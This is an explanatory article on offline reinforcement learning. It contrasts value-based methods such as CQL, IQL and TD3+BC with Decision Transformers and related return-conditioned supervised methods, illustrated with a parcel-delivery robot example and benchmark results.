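# Decision Transformers and trajectory optimisation in offline reinforcement learning: how they work and how they differ from value-based methods

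## Offline reinforcement learning and the problem of learned values

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything out as it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is too slow, too expensive or too dangerous in many settings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where clinicians would not let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but treatment histories already record what physicians did and what happened next.

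Researchers have developed two broad families of methods for learning from such records. Value-based methods estimate how good each action is and pick the one with the highest estimate. A newer family, which includes the Decision Transformer, trains a model to predict the recorded sequences and then prompts it for a high-scoring sequence. This newer family is easiest to understand as a response to a problem with the estimates that value-based methods rely on.

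### The basic terms

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels from the front desk of an office building to a room upstairs. For a month, operators steer it by remote control while a computer logs every step. At each step the robot is in a *state* (where it is, which way it faces, how much battery it has left), the operator chooses an *action*, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Crossing each stretch of floor gives a reward of −1, arriving by the ramp gives 10, and arriving by the lift gives 8 because of the wait.

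A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode, which here is one delivery. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards. A robot that drives from the desk into the corridor (−1), from the corridor to the landing (−1) and up the ramp (+10) has a return of 8. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Each operator had their own policy, and the mixture of these policies that produced the log, or *dataset*, is the *behaviour policy*. The aim is to use the dataset to find a policy with the highest possible expected return when it drives the robot. Most methods assume that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which makes the problem a *Markov decision process*.

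### Copying the record

The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action the operators took in each state. Training doesn't use rewards, so the policy copies careless operators as faithfully as careful ones. Filtered behaviour cloning, a common workaround, copies only the trajectories with the highest returns.

Cloning has a second weakness, which would remain even if every operator were perfect. Good operators keep the robot in the middle of the corridor, so the log contains few examples of a robot close to the wall. When the cloned policy steers slightly wrong, the robot drifts into a state that the log hardly covers. The policy's next prediction is worse, and the robot drifts further.

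Levine and colleagues illustrate the damage with a 2011 theorem by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. If a policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the log, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes in an episode of H steps grows as H²ε. The guarantee would improve to Hε if the learned policy could choose the actions during data collection and an expert labelled the states it reached with the right actions. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that means about one mistake per episode. A policy trained only on the log that never recovers from its first mistake would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average.

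Any policy trained offline, including a value-based one, can run into unfamiliar states in this way. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto and Gu (2021) looked at the worst of ten test episodes for each trained policy. Policies trained online varied little from episode to episode, but every offline algorithm they tried produced policies whose worst episode could fall far below the average. They suspect that unfamiliar states are the cause.

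### Action values and the Bellman update

To beat the operators, a method has to distinguish their good actions from their bad ones. Value-based methods do this by learning an *action-value function*, $Q(s,a)$, which gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. If the values are correct for the best policy, the robot only has to take the highest-valued action in each state to act well.

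The Bellman update builds these values out of single recorded steps. Each step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The update looks at $s'$, finds the action there with the highest current estimate, adds that estimate to the reward, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the sum:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the parcel example it is 1. Unlike a table, a neural network has no separate entries to overwrite, so training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared difference between the two sides.

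On the landing, taking the ramp ends the episode, so its value is its reward, 10. Taking the lift is worth 8. Driving on from the corridor gives a reward of −1 and leads to the landing, where the best action is worth 10, so driving on is worth 9. One step further back, driving on from the desk is worth −1 + 9 = 8. The final reward therefore affects the values of earlier actions one step at a time, working backwards.

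*Bootstrapping* means training an estimate towards a target that contains the model's own estimate for the next state. Unlike cloning, it allows *stitching*, which is combining parts of different trajectories into a better one that appears nowhere in the data. Suppose that every operator who started from the back door used the lift. The update still includes the value of the ramp in the back door's estimate, because other deliveries passed through the same landing and took the ramp.

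When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a program cannot check every one to find the maximum value. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to perform the maximisation by outputting the action to which the value network (the critic) assigns the highest value.

### How one wrong value spreads

The Bellman update takes the maximum over every action available in the next state, but the log covers only some of them. The landing also has a staircase that no operator ever sent the robot up. A robot that tried to climb it would topple over, for a reward of −20. The value network still outputs a number for the stairs. Because the quicker route earned more in the log and the stairs are quicker still, the network could plausibly extrapolate a value of 13.

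The update now picks 13 as the best value on the landing and passes it back:

| State and action | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, ramp | 10 | 10 |
| Landing, lift | 8 | 8 |
| Landing, stairs (never recorded) | −20 | 13 |
| Corridor, drive on | 9 | 12 |
| Desk, drive on | 8 | 11 |

Even if the log contains thousands of examples of the last two rows, they do not correct the error, because it is in the target that those examples train towards. A policy that follows the learned values takes the parcel straight to the stairs.

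This can happen even when the network's estimates are right on average. If three actions are each truly worth 10, and each estimate is independently off by −3, 0 or +3 with equal probability, the largest estimate averages 12. Maximising over noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high, and having more actions makes a large overestimate more likely.

Online, the robot would correct the mistake by trying the stairs, falling and logging a reward of −20, which would lower the estimate. An offline dataset never gains that record. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the problem *extrapolation error* and prove an exact version of it for values stored in a table. Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for an altered world, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that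 action's initial value in the table. If the entry for the stairs began at 13, it stays at 13. The error can be worse in a neural network, which shares its parameters across states and actions. Raising the estimate for the corridor can also raise the one for the stairs, which then raises the next target for the corridor.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned side by side from the same stream of data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The passive one did worse in every trial. In another, the agent trained on a million steps from an expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task, although copying the expert would have been a sensible strategy.

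A larger dataset does not reliably help. Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, traced the instability to bootstrapping from actions outside the data. In their training curves for another actor-critic algorithm, SAC, the return rises and then collapses during training. Levine and colleagues point out that this pattern persists when the dataset grows, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, in Atari video games, the standard algorithms did worse than the single policy that had produced their data.

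The errors can be very large. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared predicted with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. Even with the common safeguard of training two value networks and using the lower estimate, the predictions were too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion.

Unmodified Q-learning does sometimes work offline. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system, QT-Opt, that learned effective grasps from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the real robot improved it considerably. It is hard to predict which datasets unmodified Q-learning will work on, so most offline methods build in some protection against failure.

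### Three remedies

This protection is called *pessimism*: lowering value estimates, or restricting actions, where the data give little support. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses the simplest form, in which the algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and subtracts a penalty based on that count at every Bellman update. The algorithm would immediately stop favouring the stairs, which have a count of zero. Counting doesn't work when states are camera images or joint angles that never repeat exactly, and the three algorithms often compared with Decision Transformers each address this problem differently.

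**Conservative Q-Learning (CQL)** changes how the values learn. To the usual squared Bellman error it adds a penalty, here in the version that Kumar and colleagues use for most of their experiments:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The first term is a smooth approximation of the highest value in the state, and the second is the average value of the recorded actions. Minimising the difference pushes down the estimates for whichever actions currently look best and pushes up the estimates for those the operators took. On the landing, with estimates of 10, 8 and 13, about 95% of the downward push falls on the stairs. If the operators used the ramp and the lift equally often, the estimates for both get a net upward push.

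The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and setting it too high does harm. The penalty alone would make the values reflect the operators' habits, so ramp and lift would have equal values. Only the Bellman error keeps them different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α, with automatic tuning as the alternative. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the value CQL assigns to a policy is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value. The proof covers tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. On the three Hopper datasets, however, CQL's estimates were slightly low, by 7 to 43 points.

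**Implicit Q-Learning (IQL)**, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action in the first place. It trains a second function, $V(s)$, to estimate what the better recorded actions in a state are worth. The training loss is a lopsided squared error:

$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

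With τ = 0.5, this is the ordinary squared error (up to a constant), and $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A higher τ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action. If half the recorded actions on the landing are the ramp (value 10) and half are the lift (value 8), then $V$ is 9 at τ = 0.5 and 9.8 at τ = 0.9. The calculation never uses the estimate of 13 for the stairs. The Bellman update then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as its target, with no maximum over actions.

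Using two functions also guards against one lucky outcome making a poor action look good. $V$ gives more weight to the better *actions* in a state, while $Q$ averages over the *outcomes* of each action. IQL then trains the final policy by behaviour cloning, but weights each recorded action by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, so that better-than-expected actions count for more. At β = 0, this is plain behaviour cloning.

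*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a τ of 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best observed actions and avoiding being misled by noise in a finite sample. Kostrikov and colleagues show the benefit of a higher τ in a small U-shaped maze, where the dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that estimated only the value of the behaviour policy, and improved on it once, produced values that faded to almost nothing a short way from the goal. IQL, at τ = 0.95, recovered nearly the correct values all the way back to the start. However, $V$ cannot in theory exceed the value of the best action the data support, so if the stairs had been a good route, IQL could not have discovered it.

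**TD3+BC**, the method that Fujimoto and Gu proposed, leaves the value update alone and restrains the actor. TD3 is an online actor-critic algorithm whose actor $\pi$ simply maximises $Q$. The offline version subtracts the squared distance between the actor's choice and the recorded action:

$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

The weight λ has to adjust to the scale of $Q$, which grows with the size of the rewards while the cloning term does not. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of $Q$, so that the balance between the two terms carries over from task to task. The only other change they make is to rescale the states. Without the cloning term, performance collapsed on all the datasets except some of those recording random behaviour. The cloning term's weakness is that it pulls the policy towards whatever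 the operators did, good or bad.

All three methods have a hyperparameter (α, τ, λ) that balances improvement against safety, and it is hard to tune because offline reinforcement learning assumes that nobody can test the policy. Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL also relied on several smaller implementation choices, and that its scores fell sharply on many tasks without them. They found no evidence that CQL's developers had made those choices using anything other than the benchmark on which they reported results.

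### The benchmarks

Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) describes the three usual datasets for each task. "Medium" contains a million steps from a half-trained SAC agent. "Medium-replay" contains the 100,000 to 200,000 steps from an agent's training up to that level, and "medium-expert" adds expert trajectories to the medium ones. D4RL also includes AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal by combining parts of poor trajectories. Its Adroit tasks use a robotic hand and provide few human demonstrations, and its kitchen tasks require a robot arm to complete several jobs in a row.

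The Atari replay data record the experience of DQN, an online agent, as it learned to play video games; researchers often train on 1% or 10% of them. Robomimic covers robot-arm tasks such as lifting a cube, with separate datasets from one skilled operator, several operators of mixed ability, and partly trained agents. OGBench, from 2024, tests whether a policy can reach any goal state the user names, in mazes and object-handling tasks. Some of its datasets were built specifically to require stitching.

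Papers usually report a *normalised score*, which puts a random policy at 0 and a reference expert (for Atari, a professional player) at 100:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{reference return} - \text{random return}}$$

Scores can fall outside that range. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, Kumar and colleagues list −4.3 for SAC without a correction for offline training, which is worse than acting at random, and 36.1 for behaviour cloning. Scores also depend on the dataset version. Kostrikov and colleagues found that earlier papers, including the original Decision Transformer paper, had compared CQL scores from an older version of D4RL with their own scores from a newer version, where scores are generally higher.

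### Predicting trajectories instead of values

The remedies above all keep the Bellman update and guard against its side effects, but other methods drop it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) classes these separately, as trajectory optimisation, because they model the distribution of whole trajectories. The Decision Transformer, for instance, learns by supervised prediction which action the operators took, given the recent history and the return that followed. Its training target is always a recorded action rather than one of its own estimates, so there is no bootstrapped error to spread, and it takes no maximum that could favour a staircase with an overestimated value. To run it, the user places the robot at the front desk and specifies a return of 8, and the model predicts what an operator who went on to score 8 would have done.

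## How a Decision Transformer is trained and run

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to logs of behaviour, training a model to predict actions. The model's input includes one extra number, the reward still to come in that episode, which is taken from the log during training and set by the user when the model runs.

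### From log to tokens

The first job is to relabel the log. For every step $t$ of a trajectory that ends at step $T$, a program adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The *return-to-go* at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. No one could have known it at the time, but the finished log contains those rewards, so computing it requires only addition, with no learning. Chen and colleagues use it in place of the raw rewards because a reward describes what has already happened, and they wanted a model that chooses actions based on a future return the user specifies.

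Here are two deliveries from the parcel robot's log, one by the ramp and one by the lift:

| State | Return-to-go (ramp delivery) | Action | Return-to-go (lift delivery) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 8 | drive on | 6 | drive on |
| Corridor | 9 | drive on | 7 | drive on |
| Landing | 10 | ramp | 8 | lift |

The return-to-go rises along the route because each stretch of floor gives a reward of −1, and the return-to-go counts only rewards still to come. On the landing, the two operators chose different actions in the same state. Behaviour cloning can't distinguish these examples, but a Decision Transformer also receives the return-to-go, which is 10 for the ramp and 8 for the lift.

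Each step then becomes three *tokens*, or items in the sequence, in a fixed order:

$$(\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T)$$

Each action comes after the return-to-go and state it should depend on. Each kind of token has its own linear layer, which turns tokens into vectors of a common length, 128 numbers in these experiments. Atari screens go through a small image network instead. The model then adds a second learned vector that encodes the timestep. The three tokens from one step share this timestep vector, whereas language models give each token its own position.

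Returns in the locomotion tasks run into the thousands, while joint angles and motor commands are small numbers, so programmers usually divide the returns by a constant. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that too small a constant makes the return token dominate the input, while too large a constant may leave the return with no effect on the model's output.

The model reads only the last $K$ steps, or $3K$ tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that it needs only the latest return-to-go. Two successive returns-to-go differ by exactly the reward received between them, so the older ones add only a record of past rewards. The standard theory of decision-making with hidden states assumes that past rewards give no information about the present state beyond what the observations and actions already give. Wang and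 colleagues therefore drop the older return tokens, which shortens the transformer's input to $2K$ tokens. If the rewards did reveal something about the state that the observations and actions did not, the older tokens would be useful.

### Training on the recorded action

The tokens pass through a GPT-style transformer, the architecture that OpenAI developed for language. Its central operation is *self-attention*. Each token $i$ produces three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ (which has nothing to do with the value functions of reinforcement learning). The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the value vectors, with more weight on tokens whose keys match the query:

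$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{\langle q_i, k_{j'}\rangle}}$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the *causal mask*. It lets each position attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model cannot use an action to predict that same action.

The model predicts $a_t$ from its output at the position of the state token $s_t$. That position has access to the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier in the window, but not to $a_t$. Chen and colleagues' pseudocode is easy to misread because it labels these outputs "actions". If a programmer used the outputs at the action tokens instead, the model could copy $a_t$ from its input.

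Training draws random windows of $K$ steps from the dataset and adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error over the window. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, the error is the squared distance to the recorded action:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\big(a_t - \pi_\theta(\hat{R}_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t})\big)^2\right]$$

For discrete actions, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. If the model gives the ramp a probability of 0.7 when the return-to-go is 10, the loss on that example is 0.36. If the probability were 0.99, the loss would be 0.01.

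The two losses behave differently when the log contains several good actions for the same situation. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) gives the example of a video game with two equally long paths around an obstacle. A model that outputs probabilities can learn to go left half the time and right the other half. But squared error rewards predicting the average of the recorded actions, and the average of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead. The return-to-go does not distinguish the two paths, because both have the same return.

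Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns-to-go, but this did not improve performance. The final method is ordinary supervised learning at a modest scale. For the locomotion tasks, they trained a three-layer network for 100,000 updates, each on a batch of 64 windows.

### The execution loop

To run the model, the user chooses a target return and places the robot in its starting state. The program then repeats four operations until the episode ends:

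1. Give the model the most recent returns-to-go, states and actions, ending with the current state.
2. Carry out the action it predicts.
3. Observe the reward and the next state.
4. Subtract the reward from the current return-to-go, and append the result and the new state to the sequence.

Suppose a game awards points and the user sets a target of 10:

| Step | Return-to-go token | Reward received | Next token |
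|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

At the second step, the model predicts what a player who went on to score 7 more points would do. If the game ends after the third step with the player on 9 points, the player is 1 short of the target. The subtraction keeps the tokens consistent with the training data, where each return-to-go also equals the previous one minus the reward, but nothing in the loop forces the rewards to add up to the target.

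Bista describes the return-to-go token as a remaining budget. The model predicts one action at a time rather than a whole plan. Each prediction takes into account the result of the previous action, so the model can adjust when an action turns out differently from expected.

Subtracting a negative reward raises the target return, which can then exceed what is achievable. Suppose the parcel robot starts with a target of 8, reaches the corridor (next token 9) and then stays there for a step, receiving a reward of −1. The token is now 10, but the best possible return from the corridor is 9. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with an earlier method that used the same subtraction. They capped the target return at an estimate of the highest return achievable in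 the environment.

The user also has to choose the initial target return. Chen and colleagues based it on expert performance for Hopper and Walker2d, and on about half of expert performance for HalfCheetah, whose datasets contain relatively low returns. For Atari, they used either the highest return in the dataset or about five times that. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes starting above the theoretical maximum as general practice, to try to elicit the best behaviour the model has learned.

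### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce the idea with a small puzzle that shows how a model could do better than its data without Bellman updates. The task is to reach a goal node in a fixed network of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the goal is reached, so a path of $k$ steps has a return of $-k$, and the shortest path has the best return. The training data are 1,000 random walks of 10 steps, with no expert demonstrations.

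In this experiment the user does not set a target, because that would mean knowing the length of the shortest path in advance. The model instead learns to predict returns-to-go as well as actions. At each node it produces a probability for every possible remaining path length $k$, and the program multiplies this by a preference for short paths:

$$P(k) \;\propto\; P_{\text{model}}(k)\times(T+1-k)^{10}$$

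Here $T$ is the maximum length, 10. The second factor favours a path of 3 steps over one of 6 by $(8/5)^{10}$, or about 110 to 1. Even if the longer path were 20 times as common in the random walks, the program would usually pick a length of 3. The first factor keeps the choice realistic, because a length that no random walk from this node produced should have a probability close to zero. The model then predicts an action to match the chosen length.

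The resulting paths were much shorter than the random walks and close to the optimum. Most were segments of a recorded walk, but 15.8% were new combinations of segments from different walks. For example, suppose one walk goes from A to B and then wanders off, while another passes through B and reaches the goal one step later. When the program arrives at B from A, it draws a new path length, and a length of 1 is plausible there because of the second walk.

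A standard Decision Transformer does not do this. It gets its next return-to-go by subtracting the reward it just received, so it never reconsiders what return is achievable from its current state. Chen and colleagues note that they used the preference for high returns only in this example. The example reasonably shows that random data can contain good behaviour and that return labels help to find it, but the new combinations are weak evidence about the method they later benchmarked.

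### Where the idea came from

The idea of relabelling past behaviour with the outcome it reached is older than the transformer. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, trace it to Kaelbling's 1993 work on robots that have to reach goals. If a robot sets out for the loading bay but ends up in the kitchen, its log is still a good example of how to reach the kitchen. Hindsight experience replay, a well-known 2017 method, recomputes the rewards as though the kitchen had been the goal, then trains a value function on them. Ghosh and colleagues' method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, has no value function. It labels each action with a state the robot later reached and trains a policy to imitate the action. The drawback, according to *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), is that the policy learns nothing from the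 robot's failure to reach its original goal.

Three other papers from December 2019 used rewards in the same way. Schmidhuber called the approach *upside-down reinforcement learning* because the model takes a desired return and outputs an action, whereas a value function takes an action and predicts a return. The model is given commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any two moments in a recorded run define a command that the behaviour between them fulfilled, so a run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million training examples.

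Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm, which they illustrate with a tiny environment. From the starting state, one action earns 2 points, and a second action earns 1 point and ends the episode. After the first action, a further step loses 1 point. The algorithm should therefore choose the second action when a user wants 1 point in one step, and the first when the user wants 1 point in two steps. They knew the project looked unpromising, and they quote Barto and Dietterich, who wrote in 2004 about turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning that "In general, there is no way to do this."

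Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, reached nearly the same algorithm independently. (Kumar and Levine went on to develop CQL the following year.) They observed that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect demonstration of how to get a mediocre return. They also derived the method from a constrained optimisation problem, in which the policy should raise the expected return without moving too far from the data. In the solution, the behaviour that goes with any given return $Z$ stays exactly as it was in the data, and only the mix of returns changes:

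$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{trajectory}\mid Z) = p_{\text{data}}(\text{trajectory}\mid Z), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

A smaller β shifts the mix further towards high returns. In this derivation, supervised learning only fits the first part. The improvement comes entirely from choosing a higher $Z$, and in a Decision Transformer the user makes that choice.

These reward-conditioned methods mostly gathered new data as they learned, by setting high target rewards and adding the results to their training data. Kumar, Peng and Levine reported that their results were still significantly worse than those of the best reinforcement learning algorithms. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets and gave the policy a window of history as input. They describe the 2019 reward-conditioned policy as most similar to their own method with a window of one step.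 *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups all of these methods as return-conditioned supervised learning, and cites a more general term, *hindsight information matching*, which also covers policies that condition on goals.

### What the method leaves out

A Decision Transformer lacks four parts of a value-based method. Two of them, bootstrapping and the maximum over action values, let the overestimated value of the stairs spread in the parcel example. With discrete actions, a program may still pick the action with the highest probability, but this is the action most likely to have been recorded given the target, not the one with the highest estimated value.

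The Decision Transformer also omits the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is weighted at less than 1% of its original value, and Chen and colleagues argue that discounting can make behaviour short-sighted. An undiscounted sum of rewards avoids this but requires episodes that end. The approach is also compatible with discounted returns, which Kumar, Peng and Levine used.

The loss has no explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions, such as the one that α controls in CQL. Chen and colleagues conjecture that value-based algorithms need such pessimism because they optimise the policy against a learned, approximate value function, and this optimisation exploits the function's errors. A Decision Transformer doesn't use any learned function as an objective, so it would have no such errors to exploit and no need for the penalty.

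They did not test this explanation separately, but a simulated pricing problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gave a result that fits it. Without a pessimism penalty, fitted Q-iteration, a value-based method, earned 25% of the best possible return, while a simplified Decision Transformer earned 96%. However, behaviour cloning earned 97% on the same data, so the benefit may have come simply from imitating a good behaviour policy.

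Other evidence suggests that the conjecture is incomplete. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared a Decision Transformer with a simpler return-conditioned network on Walker2d. Neither optimises a learned function. On the medium-replay data, the simpler network's performance dropped quickly once the target return exceeded the returns in the data, while the Decision Transformer's did not. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring unfamiliar return tokens, which is possible because the return has its own token. When they merged the return and the state into a single token to prevent this, the transformer's performance also fell at high targets. At least some of the Decision Transformer's apparent ability to do without pessimism therefore seems to come from its token format.

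## What the architecture assumes and how much the transformer contributes

The Decision Transformer extends the return-conditioned policies of 2019 with a window of history and a transformer to process it. Researchers have since removed or replaced the history, the transformer and the return tokens to find out what the method's performance depends on.

### The history window

In a Markov decision process, the present state is all a policy needs. A single Atari screen falls short of this, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so researchers usually stack several consecutive frames into one state. Chen and colleagues did so too, which should have made a longer history unnecessary. Yet scores fell in all four games when they cut the window to one step:

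| Game | Full window | One-step window | Full window, no return tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The full window was 50 steps in Pong and 30 in the other games. The last column shows behaviour cloning with the same network. Behaviour cloning beat the one-step Decision Transformer in every game, so removing the history lowered scores more than removing the return did. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the Breakout runs varied widely, but the drop in Pong is much larger than the variation between runs.

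Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model identify which policy produced the data. The Atari logs mix weak and strong versions of DQN, which acted differently on the same screen. Suppose one of the parcel robot's operators weaves down the corridor and always takes the lift, while another drives straight and always takes the ramp. On the landing the state is the same for both, but the last few steps show who is driving. Chen and colleagues did not test this idea, and they add that a longer window may simply improve training, since a 30-step window gives the model 30 actions to predict instead of one.

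A model given past actions in its window may also learn to repeat the most recent one. In the corridor, "drive on" nearly always follows "drive on", so a model could achieve a low training loss this way and still fail on the landing, where it has to turn. When the model runs, the earlier actions in the window are its own, so one mistake can lead to another.

Some evidence on this comes from MemoryDT, a small Decision Transformer that Joseph Bloom trained for *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*. In its task, an agent sees a key or a ball and then must walk to the matching object. A third of the training episodes came from a competent agent, and the rest from the same agent acting much more randomly. In one part of the trained network, action tokens attended to earlier actions. Bloom suspected that this was either a form of memorisation or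 a way to identify which agent to imitate. When he steered the agent off its usual route with a target return of 0, the predicted actions became much more varied, as if the model had switched to imitating the random agent. That fits Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, but it also suggests that a mistake in the context window could lead the model to imitate a careless agent and make more mistakes.

In other tasks the window adds little. For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom trained models with windows of 1, 3 and 9 steps on a grid world with moving obstacles, and the model that most reliably performed well had a one-step window. In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) used simulated robots to test a version that splits each episode into separate 20-step chunks, so that the first action in each chunk depends on a single state and return-to-go. It did about as well as a standard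 Decision Transformer.

### Memory beyond the window

History is essential in *partially observable* tasks, where the present state leaves out something the agent saw earlier and still needs. If a clerk tells the parcel robot the room number only once, at the front desk, the robot must remember it upstairs.

The window must also be long enough to include the information the model needs to choose its action. Waide and Lieck gave a Decision Transformer a five-step window and a task in which a left-or-right instruction appeared six steps before the model had to act on it. The model did no better than chance. A longer window would solve this, but self-attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the window's length.

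Their alternative, Decision Titan, adds a small memory network, $M$, whose weights keep changing while the model runs. The model turns each input into a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the program adjusts the weights of $M$ to reduce the error

$$\lVert M(k) - v \rVert^2$$

If the model later produces a query close to $k$, the memory network returns something close to $v$. The update also includes a forgetting rate, which shrinks old weights, and momentum, which carries earlier updates forward.

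Waide and Lieck tested this by having the model read up to ten digits, wait, and then repeat them in order. With a five-step window, Decision Titan learned to recall the digits after a wait of 100 steps. One version trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps still made no mistakes when the wait was 175 steps.

Recall was perfect when the environment labelled each digit with its position, both when presenting it and when asking for it. When the environment gave only a single signal to start repeating, the model lost about 5.7 of 10 points, while random guessing would lose 9. The memory also degrades over time, probably because every update alters the weights that store older information. Waide and Lieck point to another design that overwrites only the least recently used part of its memory and has worked in corridors of a million steps.

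The experiment also exposed an assumption about episode length. Versions that numbered every step from the start of the episode performed worst when waits were longer, because the later numbers had never occurred in training. The original Decision Transformer's timestep vectors probably have the same weakness.

### A small network instead of the transformer

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) replaced the transformer with an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network takes only the current state and a desired outcome as input, with no history. The outcome can be a goal state or a return expressed as an average reward per step.

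On the D4RL locomotion tasks, the small network averaged 54.7 when conditioned on returns, and the Decision Transformer averaged 57.0. In AntMaze, the small network scored higher, 25.6 to 19.8. The choice of outcome to condition on mattered far more than the choice of network. In the kitchen tasks, the small network scored 1.0 when conditioned on returns and 54.0 when conditioned on goals, although only a user who knows what the reward function rewards can set a goal.

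Chen and colleagues also tried a small network with a one-step window, and it did worse than the transformer. They report this for Atari, where the input is a stack of images and the data mix many policies. Emmons and colleagues instead used tasks that describe the state in a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and positions. Both results can be right, because the transformer adds little when the state is compact and complete but may add a lot when it isn't.

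The network had to be large by the standards of reinforcement learning. Emmons and colleagues found that wider networks did better on Hopper's medium-expert data and on one of the kitchen datasets. They think this is because a return-conditioned policy has to represent the behaviour that goes with every outcome in the data, good or bad, while an ordinary policy represents only one way of acting. They suggest that poor choices of network size may explain why earlier researchers thought the approach needed more complicated methods.

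The effect of regularisation was harder to predict. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation, helped on the small kitchen dataset of human demonstrations. It hurt performance on Hopper's medium-expert data and in an AntMaze task, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm pushes an object.

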